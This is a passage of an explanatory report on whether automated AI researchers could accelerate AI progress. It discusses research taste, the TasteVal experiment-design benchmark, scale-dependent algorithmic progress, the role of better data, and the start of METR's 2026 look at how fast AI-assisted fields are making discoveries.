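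Rising compute also makes it harder to say how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR attributed about 80 percent of it to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI would have given Anthropic a reason to buy more experimental compute, because faster researchers have more ideas worth testing. Counting that extra compute separately brings AI's share below 50 percent. The calculation takes progress to be proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling labour alone makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, and doubling both inputs makes it twice as fast. This equation sets σ at one, so the estimate of each input's contribution depends on the assumption that thinking can replace experiments to that degree, which the calculation does not test.

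A better test might be to watch how companies divide their chips between automated researchers and experiments. Suppose a day of automated research became 100 times cheaper while experiments cost the same. If a company wanted the most research for its money, its ratio of spending on automated researchers to spending on experiments would fall to a quarter of its previous level if σ were 0.7, stay the same if σ were one, and rise 100-fold if σ were two.

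OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. This is only weak evidence of a high elasticity, because agents were also taking over work they could not do before, and much of their work replaced human labour, not experiments. Changes in how companies divide their chips will be more informative once agents can already do most of the research and are mainly getting cheaper.

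## Can better judgement get more out of each experiment?

The elasticity of substitution describes what a company gains from more thinking of the same quality. Better thinking could also make each experiment more useful. Suppose a company can run 100 experiments a month and 10 of them lead to improvements. If its researchers chose experiments well enough that 20 led to improvements, the company would gain as much as from doubling its experimental compute.

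### Taste as a multiplier

The AI Futures Project builds this idea into its forecasts with a simple product:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Experiment throughput, the rate at which a company can run experiments, depends on coding labour and experimental compute. The elasticity of substitution between them is below 1 (about 0.87 at the original median settings), so extra coding labour can raise throughput only up to a limit. Taste multiplies throughput, so this limit does not apply to it. If unlimited coding labour could raise throughput at most fivefold, a fourfold improvement in taste would raise the limit on research effort to 20-fold. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) therefore argues that any intelligence explosion in software would come mainly from better taste.

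The model measures taste by how much value a researcher gets from each experiment. The median researcher has a taste of 1, and the best in a thousand had a taste of 3.7 in the original version. An AI's taste rises by a fixed number of standard deviations on this human scale whenever effective compute grows tenfold. The forecasters chose that number by looking at how quickly AI had passed through the human range in other skills. The scale also has to extend far beyond any human. An AI nine standard deviations above the median would get about 45 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher, and nobody knows whether such good judgement is possible.

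Better taste speeds up the search for efficiency, and greater efficiency produces AI with better taste. If this loop alone is enough to make progress accelerate, the forecasters call it a "taste-only singularity". This requires taste to improve faster than ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.6, for example, each doubling of efficiency makes further growth 1.52 times as hard (2^0.6), so taste has to rise by more than 52 percent per doubling.

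### Does it help to think longer before each experiment?

In *You can't skip exploration*, Oliver Sourbut says that research output depends on how many experiments people run, how much general understanding they draw from each one, and how well they choose them. Researchers choose well partly by planning, which means reasoning about proposals and refining them, and partly through taste, a feel for which experiments will be informative that they learn from earlier experiments. Sourbut argues that even the best reasoner would have to run experiments to learn details that nobody knows yet.

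Sourbut also thinks that longer planning brings steeply diminishing returns. In the simplest case, a researcher thinks up many proposals and picks the best. If the proposals' value follows a bell curve, the best of ten is on average 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical proposal. The best of 100 is 2.5 standard deviations better, the best of 1,000 is 3.2 and the best of 10,000 is 3.9. Each tenfold increase in thinking adds less than the one before, even if the researcher always recognises the best proposal.

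The argument is weaker if a few ideas are far better than all the others. If ideas ten times as good were a hundredth as common, the best of ten times as many proposals would be about three times as good. Sourbut also accepts that researchers can build on earlier proposals instead of starting afresh, and that this may work better than picking from a list.

Taste also becomes less useful as a field changes, because intuitions about older methods stop applying, and AI changes quickly. To stay ahead, an AI system would need to learn from many more experiments or learn more from each one. Copies of the same system can share what they observe, so together they could gather more experience than any person. But if taste depends on a steady supply of experiments, a shortage of compute would also slow improvements in taste. The AI Futures Model leaves this out because it ties an AI's taste to effective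 compute rather than experience.

### How TasteVal separates taste from coding

Forecasters had to rely on their own judgement about how fast taste improves until October 2026, when P-Zero Research published a direct measurement. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI designs experiments and interprets their results once somebody else has chosen the problem. They wrote eight tasks in areas such as selecting training data, training language models, and making models resistant to hostile prompts. They keep these tasks secret so that future models cannot train on them, but they published an extra task that they did not use in the test.

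In the published task, the researcher chooses 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but 12 million of Zulu, and it includes a lot of junk such as menus and cookie notices. A fixed program trains a small model on the chosen text and measures how badly the model predicts new text in each language. All nine languages count equally, so the researcher has to decide how strictly to filter the text and how often to repeat the scarce Zulu documents.

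The person or AI model under test acted as the "Researcher" and described each experiment in words. A separate AI agent, the "Coder", wrote the code, ran it and reported the numbers without interpreting them. The Coder was always Claude Opus 4.8, and it was not told whether the Researcher was a person or a model. One AI monitor rejected descriptions so vague that the Coder would have had to make research decisions, and another rejected reports that contained advice.

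Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on a single Nvidia H100 chip and a limit of 120 hours overall. The Researcher could run only one experiment at a time, but thinking did not count towards the 40 hours.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each expert spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field before starting. The experts had the same budget and the same Coder as the models, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. Each of the 20 AI models, released between 2023 and 2026, attempted each task six times, and its average score was compared with that baseline.

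The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the best expert takes all 40 hours to reach a certain score and a model reaches it in 20, the model's multiplier is 40/20, or 2. A model that needs all 40 hours to reach a score the expert reached in 10 has a multiplier of 0.25. This comparison works badly when the model and the expert are far apart, so Jaffe and Sherburn compared the oldest models with GPT-4 and the newest with Claude Opus 5.0, then converted the results to the expert scale.

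A second measure, the performance multiplier, compares final scores regardless of time. It is 0 for a deliberately weak solution and 1 for the best expert's solution.

### Faster than the experts, but only slightly better

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75 to 3.70 | 1.09 |
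| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77 to 3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.69 to 2.33 | 1.11 |
| Best human expert | 1 | | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16 to 0.54 | 0.70 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.14 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.22 |

Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much compute as the best experts. Its average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, including wages. This is good evidence that a better reasoner can learn more from each experiment, at least on tasks like these. But the saving in compute is far smaller than the hypothetical one in *Think Twice*, where ten experiments replace a thousand.

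Between 2023 and December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14.0 months. Since the release of GPT-5.2 that December, it has doubled every 3.0 months, with a 95 percent interval of 1.7 to 5.0. Jaffe and Sherburn trust this trend more than the figure for any one model, because a model's multipliers on different tasks often differ by factors of ten or more. They still found the faster doubling when they varied the method. The evidence was weakest when they dropped the two newest models, but a clear break in the trend still appeared in 82 percent of their resampled data sets.

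The performance multiplier, which is based on final scores, grew more slowly. It doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant break. Both trends can be right because progress slows towards the end of a run. If an expert's last 20 hours raise the score by only 10 percent, a model that is 10 percent ahead at the halfway point has already matched the expert's final score, so its compute multiplier is two. Near expert level, a small lead in score can therefore produce a large compute multiplier. The faster trend matters more to a company that is short of compute. The slower trend suggests that models have mostly learned to reach good results sooner, and have improved much less at surpassing the experts' best results.

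The experts were still better at judging whether a result meant anything. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied from run to run, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time. Older models such as o1 often did little more than adjust the settings of their first working solution.

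Giving the coding to a separate agent does not seem to have hurt the models' performance. Claude Opus 4.8 had a compute multiplier of 0.80 when it did both jobs and 0.84 when it worked through the Coder.

### How far can thinking stand in for an experiment?

To test whether more thinking helps, Jaffe and Sherburn ran Claude Opus 5.0 at three levels of reasoning effort. They also ran a fourth version that had to write at least 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle during an experiment. This version often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment early, and it searched the literature more widely.

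Efficiency rose with the amount of thinking across the four versions. The last step made the model 1.38 times as efficient with compute and cost 53 percent more in total. The interval for that gain runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped. If the central estimate is right, the gain was worth about six weeks of progress at the recent pace. These results are too imprecise to test Sourbut's claim about how quickly the gains shrink as thinking increases.

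A researcher who could predict the result of an experiment would not need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier runs on four of the tasks. They gave the models a description of each experiment, along with the earlier experiments in the same run and their scores. They measured prediction error relative to the typical change in score from one experiment to the next, so an error of 0.5 is half of that change.

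Using the last score as the forecast gave an average error of 0.61. No forecaster could reach zero error, because the same experiment gives slightly different results each time. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated 24 experiments nine times each and estimated that even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21. Models have closed half the gap between these two figures, which puts their error at about 0.41. On the current trend, they would close 90 percent of it by October 2030. The leading models can therefore use experiments more efficiently than experts, but they still need experiments to find out what works.

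The tasks also gave the Researcher a clear and reliable score after every experiment, which AI companies often lack. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score and did not say how they calculated it. Claude Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither drop is statistically significant with so few tasks. The experts had always seen their scores, so their performance might have dropped as much without them.

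Both models responded by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled its guess about the hidden test. Opus 4.5 usually set aside some of its training data for testing, and the resulting tests often predicted the real score badly. This fits Scannell and Bosley's argument that, in drug research, a slightly less accurate test can cancel out a large gain in the number of candidates.

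None of the successful solutions depended on a new invention. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model search the literature and sort 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. Some only tuned a known recipe, some combined published methods, and a few changed the structure of a published method. None contained a component missing from the literature. The same was true of the experts' submissions, of which 20 percent tuned a known recipe, 72 percent combined published methods and 8 percent changed the structure of one. A search through about 1,600 experiments from the models' best runs found no inventions either.

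Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much, so this does not show that AI lacks an ability experts have. But it means the rapid trend since December 2025 reflects progress in using known methods, and Jaffe and Sherburn warn that it may slow if further gains require new ideas.

### What a faster trend does to the forecasts

To use these results in existing forecasts, Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model's compute multiplier with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since GPT-5.2, the multiplier has doubled every 4.6 points, compared with every 15.7 points before. The settings that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project used in August 2026 imply a doubling about every 8 points.

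A doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points, so taste rises by about 48 percent per doubling under Kokotajlo's settings and by 97 percent on the TasteVal trend. In the example with a β of 0.6, taste has to rise by more than 52 percent. Kokotajlo's settings fall just short of that, while the TasteVal trend is well above it.

Jaffe and Sherburn ran the AI Futures Model 10,000 times with Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged. Superintelligence here means an AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, outperforms the best humans by twice as much as they outperform the median professional.

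| Result | Kokotajlo's August settings | With the TasteVal trend |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that better taste alone causes acceleration | 51% | 88% |
| Median date of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Jaffe and Sherburn call these naive extrapolations, not forecasts. They assume that the trend since December 2025 continues and applies to research at AI companies as well as to small tasks. They also assume that the parts of taste they did not test, such as choosing problems, improve just as quickly. The measurement is also uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling, which includes the 8 points that Kokotajlo had already assumed. The August settings are out of date, because the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts again in November.

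Lifland and colleagues had seen early results from TasteVal before they published their August update. Lifland raised his estimates in response, and the results also influenced Halstead's. Kokotajlo did not change his because he already expected faster progress. The last column of the next table converts their estimates into a common unit, using 15 ECI points per tenfold increase in effective compute.

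| Source | Standard deviations gained per tenfold increase in effective compute | Taste of a top researcher relative to the median | Rise in taste per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before | 2.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 times |
| Lifland, after | 2.3 | 4 | 2.8 times |
| Halstead | 2.69 | 4.35 | 3.6 times |
| Kokotajlo | 3 | 4 | 3.8 times |
| TasteVal trend | | | 9.6 times |

Better taste also makes it easier to meet Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration, which is that each ECI point must increase research effort by about 15 percent. They estimate the actual increase at about 9 percent, but their model has no separate term for better use of experiments. On the TasteVal trend, each point makes experimental compute about 15 percent more productive (ln 2 / 4.6 = 0.151). If half of a company's research spending goes on experiments, this provides about half of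 the required increase, and the rest has to come from more capable AI researchers.

Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that they would do so if the "return to researcher quality" is above about 0.21. This return measures how much more research the same computing power produces when the AI running on it improves. Cunningham and colleagues put it between 0.15 and 0.3, so most of their range is above the threshold.

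However, the calculation assumes that AI directs every experiment and that none of the research budget goes to people. If a third of the budget still paid for human researchers, only the upper half of the range would be enough, and even those values would fall short once experiments took more than about 30 percent of spending. The calculation also assumes that existing estimates of AI's contribution leave out the gain from choosing better experiments. If they already include it, adding the TasteVal figure counts the same gain twice.

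### From one chip to a company's research

A compute multiplier of two means reaching the same result in half the time on the same chip, which is not necessarily equivalent to reaching it in the same time with half as many chips. Jaffe and Sherburn allowed only one experiment at a time, so a Researcher could use every result to plan the next experiment. An AI company runs many experiments at once. Extra chips let it try more ideas in each round but do not give it more rounds to learn from.

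The tasks were also much smaller than those in commercial research. Scoring usually took less than ten minutes, and nobody had to coordinate with other researchers. TasteVal does not test whether a Researcher can tell which small results will hold in a large training run.

Other features of the test may have understated what AI can do. Jaffe and Sherburn made little effort to get the best performance out of the models, and spent about a thirtieth as much on each AI run as on each expert run. They also think AI's advantage may be growing faster when it can run experiments in parallel. Companies may not yet have trained their models specifically to design experiments, in which case gains could come faster once they do.

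### Decisions in real research

Evidence from research inside a company is less favourable to AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026) describes a test based on the company's researchers' work with Claude between January and March 2026. Anthropic found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour while investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. It showed various models the work up to each of these points and asked them to propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, given the outcome of the session, judged whether the model's or the researcher's step was better.

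The judge preferred the suggestions of Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, to the researcher's own move in 51 percent of cases, and those of Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, in 64 percent. This shows that the models improved, but not that they make better decisions than researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher went wrong. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong move, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

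These figures give a rough idea of how the models compare overall. If every decision belonged to one of the two groups, more than two-thirds of the researchers' decisions would have to be detours for the judge to prefer Mythos Preview more than half the time. That seems unlikely for skilled researchers, though many decisions probably fall between the two groups. Anthropic also never carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge knew the result of the researcher's choice but had to guess the result of the model's. In TasteVal, the Coder ran the experiments that each model proposed.

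Favaro and Clark think that people are still better than AI at deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. They argue that AI could greatly accelerate research anyway, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If people only had to set the direction, each could steer much more work. But people would still limit the pace of research, and the calculation based on Cunningham and colleagues' condition shows how much that can weaken self-sustaining acceleration.

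### Who chooses the problem?

Early tests of problem choice give mixed results. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI's research with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found almost the opposite. It gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the researchers fairly well on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

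The two tests measure different things. *IdeaTaste* scores proposals by how closely they resemble what people went on to publish, so a good idea that nobody pursued counts against the model. Political science also differs from AI research, where a company can quickly test whether a direction is promising. Neither result shows how fast AI is getting better at choosing problems in AI research, which is what the forecasts need. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) answers that broader question with a no, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

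The forecasts are sensitive to this gap. Suppose research taste depends equally on experiment design and problem choice, and is the geometric mean of the two. If experiment design keeps improving at the TasteVal rate, but problem choice improves only as fast as experiment design did before December 2025, overall taste doubles every 7.1 ECI points. That is close to the 8 points in Kokotajlo's August settings, so most of the shift in the forecast would disappear.

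## Did past progress in AI come from ideas or from larger training runs?

Forecasters estimate the returns to research from how fast algorithmic efficiency has grown, and they assume this growth came from researchers finding better methods. But AI companies were also training much larger models every year. If some of the measured gains depended on this increase in scale, automated researchers working with a fixed stock of chips could not repeat those gains.

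### Efficiency as what compute leaves unexplained

Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they estimate how much larger training runs alone should have improved models, then credit the rest of the improvement to algorithms. Economists measure productivity similarly, by subtracting the contribution of extra workers and machines from the growth in output. In both fields, the remainder includes the effects of any factors that researchers didn't measure.

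The threefold yearly gain that many forecasts use comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). Their paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, uses results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It starts from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters and the amount of text it trained on, and treats each year as equivalent to a fixed percentage increase in both. Their best estimate is that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold gain each year, or roughly 22,000-fold over the whole period. Larger training runs still contributed more to the improvement in performance than better algorithms did.

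Later estimates of efficiency growth are mostly higher but no more precise. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates sixfold, tenfold or twentyfold a year, depending on the method. In a 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho guesses about tenfold a year across all stages of training, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. Some estimates depend on very few models, which can make them unreliable. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from those two models alone would imply that efficiency grows by a factor of 5^12, or 244 million, a year.

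The threefold figure could also be far too high. Companies choose their algorithms and their data together, so a statistical estimate of one's effect may include some of the other's. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) compared the estimated effect of extra data with experiments that kept the algorithm fixed. Its first rough estimate was that the true growth rate was a ninth of the published one, which would mean a gain of about 13 percent a year (3^(1/9) = 1.13). Ho, whose own paper this concerns, calls it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

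High estimates are also hard to believe because GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart, have broadly similar designs. At tenfold a year, efficiency would have grown about a million-fold in that time. Ho thinks the mismatch arises partly because some gains appear only in large training runs, and partly because much of the improvement came from better data.

### Taking innovations out one at a time

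In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They took a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, swapped one component at a time for an alternative, such as an older optimizer, and measured how much compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most swaps changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the innovations they tested, including the transformer itself, made training 7.9 times as efficient, less than the 21.7 times they would have got by multiplying the separate gains. Even with published estimates for other innovations, such as better data, the total stayed below 100.

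They then tested whether the gains grow with the size of the training run. They trained modern transformers, transformers with components from around 2017, and long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read text one token at a time and were standard before the transformer. None had more than 29 million parameters. In each family, the part of the error that training can remove fell as a power of compute:

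removable error = constant × (compute)^(−α)

The exponent α was 0.093 for modern transformers, 0.089 for older transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. Ten times as much compute therefore cut the removable error by 19 percent in a modern transformer and by 14 percent in an LSTM. With these exponents, the transformer's advantage grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. In the experiments, it rose from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one.

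Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the compute that developers were using in 2023.

| Source of the gain | Estimated gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with early transformers | 352 times |
| Correcting the balance between model size and training text | 3.7 times |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times |
| All together | About 3,360 times |

The transformer and the corrected balance account for 88 percent of the total gain, measured in doublings, and the gains from both depend on scale. At much smaller scales, the same decade of research may have improved efficiency only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give for hardware.

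The 3,360-fold total is very uncertain, because it extends the curves to training runs many thousands of times larger than any in the experiments. Making the gap between the exponents 25 percent smaller or larger gives totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the total in those cases, so that finding is more reliable than the total. The total may also be too low, because Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (Tillman, 2026) cites studies that put the gain at 7-fold or 20-fold in large runs and found that it grows with compute.

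When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on what researchers compare new models with. Suppose a company trains the same kind of transformer every year on a growing budget. Even if nobody discovered anything, the models' efficiency would appear to rise by about 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs, but would stay flat compared with earlier transformers.

Records of commercial models also suggest that compute matters most for the best ones. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Over that period, advances shared across the industry made training 7.5 times as efficient, while the compute behind the top-scoring model grew almost 5,000-fold. Mertens et al. attribute 80 to 90 percent of the best models' performance to compute.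 The 5,000-fold figure is rough because it depends on an estimate for GPT-4.5, whose training compute OpenAI has not published.

Among smaller models, efficiency mattered more. The compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold, so better methods can achieve a lot without larger runs. However, some small models are trained on the outputs of large ones (distillation), so their progress can still depend on someone training the large model. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes argues that distillation is the main reason the cost of running a model of a given quality has fallen about threefold a year. Tadepalli uses a price-based estimate of this kind, 3.22-fold a year, as one measure of efficiency growth.

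### What happens when compute stops growing?

Most forecasts treat capability as algorithms multiplied by training compute, or *A* × *T*. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with a deliberately extreme alternative, min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where min means the smaller of the two. Under that formula, better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to take advantage of them.

| Algorithms (*A*) | Compute (*T*) | *A* × *T* | min(*A*, *T*) × *T* |
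|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

If automated researchers raise the quality of algorithms from 10 to 1,000 while compute stays at 10, the usual formula predicts that capability rises from 100 to 10,000. Under the alternative, capability stays at 100 because the new algorithms are useless until the company gets more chips.

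Eth, Davidson and Houlden all ask what would happen without new chips, so their forecasts need something close to the usual formula. Progress probably depends only partly on scale, because Gundlach and colleagues found some gains even in very small models. But even partial dependence could determine whether progress accelerates. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that efficiency grows threefold a year, but they also cite an estimate of only 1.5-fold for small training runs. If researchers can achieve only 1.5-fold growth without larger runs, the returns to research fall from one to 0.37 (ln 1.5 / ln 3). Each ECI point would then have to raise research effort by about 42 percent, instead of 15 percent, for progress to sustain itself.

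Ho's estimate of tenfold growth has the opposite effect, since it would imply returns of about 2.1 if research alone had produced that growth. After weighing both corrections, he considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than before. He still gives about a 15 percent chance to a 100,000-fold gain from software in one year, within the 10 to 40 percent range Davidson gave for a similar event.

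Cunningham and colleagues also reply to their own objection. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected runs to be large. They had little reason to look for methods that make the most of small runs, although university laboratories do this to some extent because they have little compute. If the supply of chips stopped growing, automated researchers could search for those methods instead. Nobody knows how many exist, and past rates of progress are a poor guide because so few people have looked.

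Tillman adds that scale-dependence could make an explosion either less or more likely. It means past progress at a fixed scale was slower than forecasters thought. But larger training runs may make new kinds of improvement possible, so automated researchers who start with far more compute than companies have today might find many algorithms that would not work now. Forecasters therefore have to specify the level at which they hold compute fixed.

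### How much of it was better data?

Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that the progress not explained by more compute comes mostly from better training data. His main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, which has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mainly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's developers added large amounts of synthetic text about mathematics, code and other subjects that benchmarks test. Millidge says he is arguing from experience rather than detailed evidence, and he proposes testing the claim by training old and new designs on both old and new data with the same compute.

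Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined model designs with public text collections from 2019 to 2025 and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The gains overlapped, so the newest design and data together gave only about a 15-fold improvement, or 1.57-fold a year.

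A rough calculation by Byrnes supports the same conclusion. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, built a small model called nanochat that matches GPT-2 and cost $73 to train, about a six-hundredth of what GPT-2 cost. Byrnes suggests that data could account for a factor of 8 in this reduction, cheaper hardware for 6, better learning algorithms for 5 and faster code for 2.5. These are guesses that he chose so that they multiply to the total.

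Patel and Han's result is good evidence about small models but weaker evidence about the best ones. They note that much research on model design aimed to keep very large runs stable and affordable, and a small test cannot show the value of that work. Selecting data carefully may also help large models less, because they have room to learn from text of mixed quality. Tillman cites a study in which, with enough compute, training on unfiltered data worked best.

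Efficiency in Patel and Han's experiment doubled every 18 months, but it would have doubled only about every three years if the designs alone had improved. The pace of future progress may therefore depend on whether AI can keep improving the data.

There are good reasons to think automated researchers can do much of the work of improving training data. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt points out that they could test many past improvements by training models on different data and comparing the results. TasteVal's published task requires this kind of work. In mathematics and coding, models can also produce their own training data by attempting problems and checking the answers. Ho thinks the objection from scale may apply less to this kind of progress, because it may depend less on ever larger training runs.

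If AI can't produce the necessary data, progress could slow even with unlimited researchers. Choosing better text from the web draws on a limited supply, which Chan and colleagues report will grow too slowly to sustain even today's rate of progress after 2028. Companies already pay experts to write training examples, and Millidge estimates that two suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion. He thinks covering every human skill this way would be slow and extremely expensive, and the need to do so made him expect advanced AI somewhat later.

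Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, and concludes that a data shortage would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it. That conclusion is most plausible for AI research, where feedback comes faster than in fields such as biology.

### How three advances came about

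The scarce input in AI has changed over time. In a 2024 comment that Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, Karpathy recalled that around 2011 he would hardly have known what to do with a computer ten times as large, because the field lacked good ideas. After GPT-3 showed in 2020 that larger models kept getting better at many tasks, he would have known exactly how to use such a computer.

**The transformer** began with reasoning about hardware. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google started from networks that read a sentence one word at a time and used a mechanism called attention to look back at earlier words. Reading in sequence wastes chips that can do many calculations at once, so they kept the attention and removed the sequential part. They tested this and it worked. Their largest model trained for three and a half days on eight chips, so the discovery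 needed the right kind of chip but not an unusually large run. Their argument did not imply that the transformer's advantage would keep growing with compute, which became clear only after others had trained much larger models. Tillman thinks somebody would have found the transformer eventually, because with today's compute even a badly built one would obviously beat an LSTM.

**Correcting the balance between model size and training text** took large experiments. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and found that the amount of text should grow as fast as the model. Byrnes gives two likely reasons for the delay. The mistake mattered little until training runs became huge, and exposing it took many expensive runs. But later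 researchers traced part of the mistake to details of the original experiments, such as not counting some of the parameters. More careful work on small models might have caught it sooner, so better judgement could have saved some of the compute.

**Reasoning models**, which write out a long series of steps before they answer, combined older ideas. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, a decades-old technique in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google had shown that writing out the steps helped models solve problems, but mainly models with about 100 billion parameters or more.

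Reinforcement learning only works if the model sometimes succeeds. A model that solves a problem 15 percent of the time has a 93 percent chance of getting at least one of 16 attempts right. If it succeeds only once in 10,000 attempts, that chance is 0.16 percent, and the model has almost nothing to learn from. Millidge says the method began to work well partly because ordinary training had made models good enough to succeed sometimes. Ho thinks reinforcement learning would probably have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2. The min(*A*, *T*) formula describes this fairly well, since the ideas existed before the models were large enough to benefit from them.

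Once models were large enough, however, training them to reason brought big gains without larger base models. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning training improved results on some science and mathematics benchmarks about as much as a tenfold increase in initial training compute would have. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If this industry newsletter is right, 18 months of progress came from later stages of training. But OpenAI was also using more and more compute for reinforcement learning, so this progress didn't happen on a fixed compute budget either.

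### Why the records cannot settle it

Ideas and compute grew together because better methods encouraged investors to pay for larger runs, and the prospect of larger runs encouraged researchers to look for methods suited to them. Both formulas fit perfectly if we look only at the first and last rows of the table of formulas, where algorithms and compute both rise from 10 to 1,000. As with cognitive labour and experimental compute, we could use the records to tell the formulas apart only if one input had grown without the other.

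Controlled experiments avoid this problem by changing the algorithm or the data while holding compute fixed, but so far they have been tiny. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 calculations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest commercial runs now exceed 10^26, ten million times as many. An AI company could learn more by retraining an older design on current data, and a current design on older data, at several sizes close to those of its commercial models. If the gains from its recent research shrank quickly as the runs got smaller, the company should expect much less progress from automated researchers once its training compute stopped growing.

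## Where has AI already sped up discovery, and does the gain last?

Discoveries made since researchers began using AI are a more direct test than the history of AI. If AI is already a capable researcher, the fields that use it should be making discoveries faster than before.

### What METR found in August 2026

In August 2026 METR compared the pace of public discovery in three fields: software vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit), mathematics, and optimisation (making an algorithm faster or better at a fixed task). It counted every discovery, whether or not anyone credited AI, and looked for a change of pace around January 2026. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR expects some mistakes remain.

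Reports of vulnerabilities rose sharply.

| Software | Reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | 2026 count ends | Marked as AI finds in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, which transfers data | 9 | 36 | 24 June | 15 |
| OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic | 6 | 39 | 5 August | 18, and perhaps 9 more |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 | 4 August | 37 |
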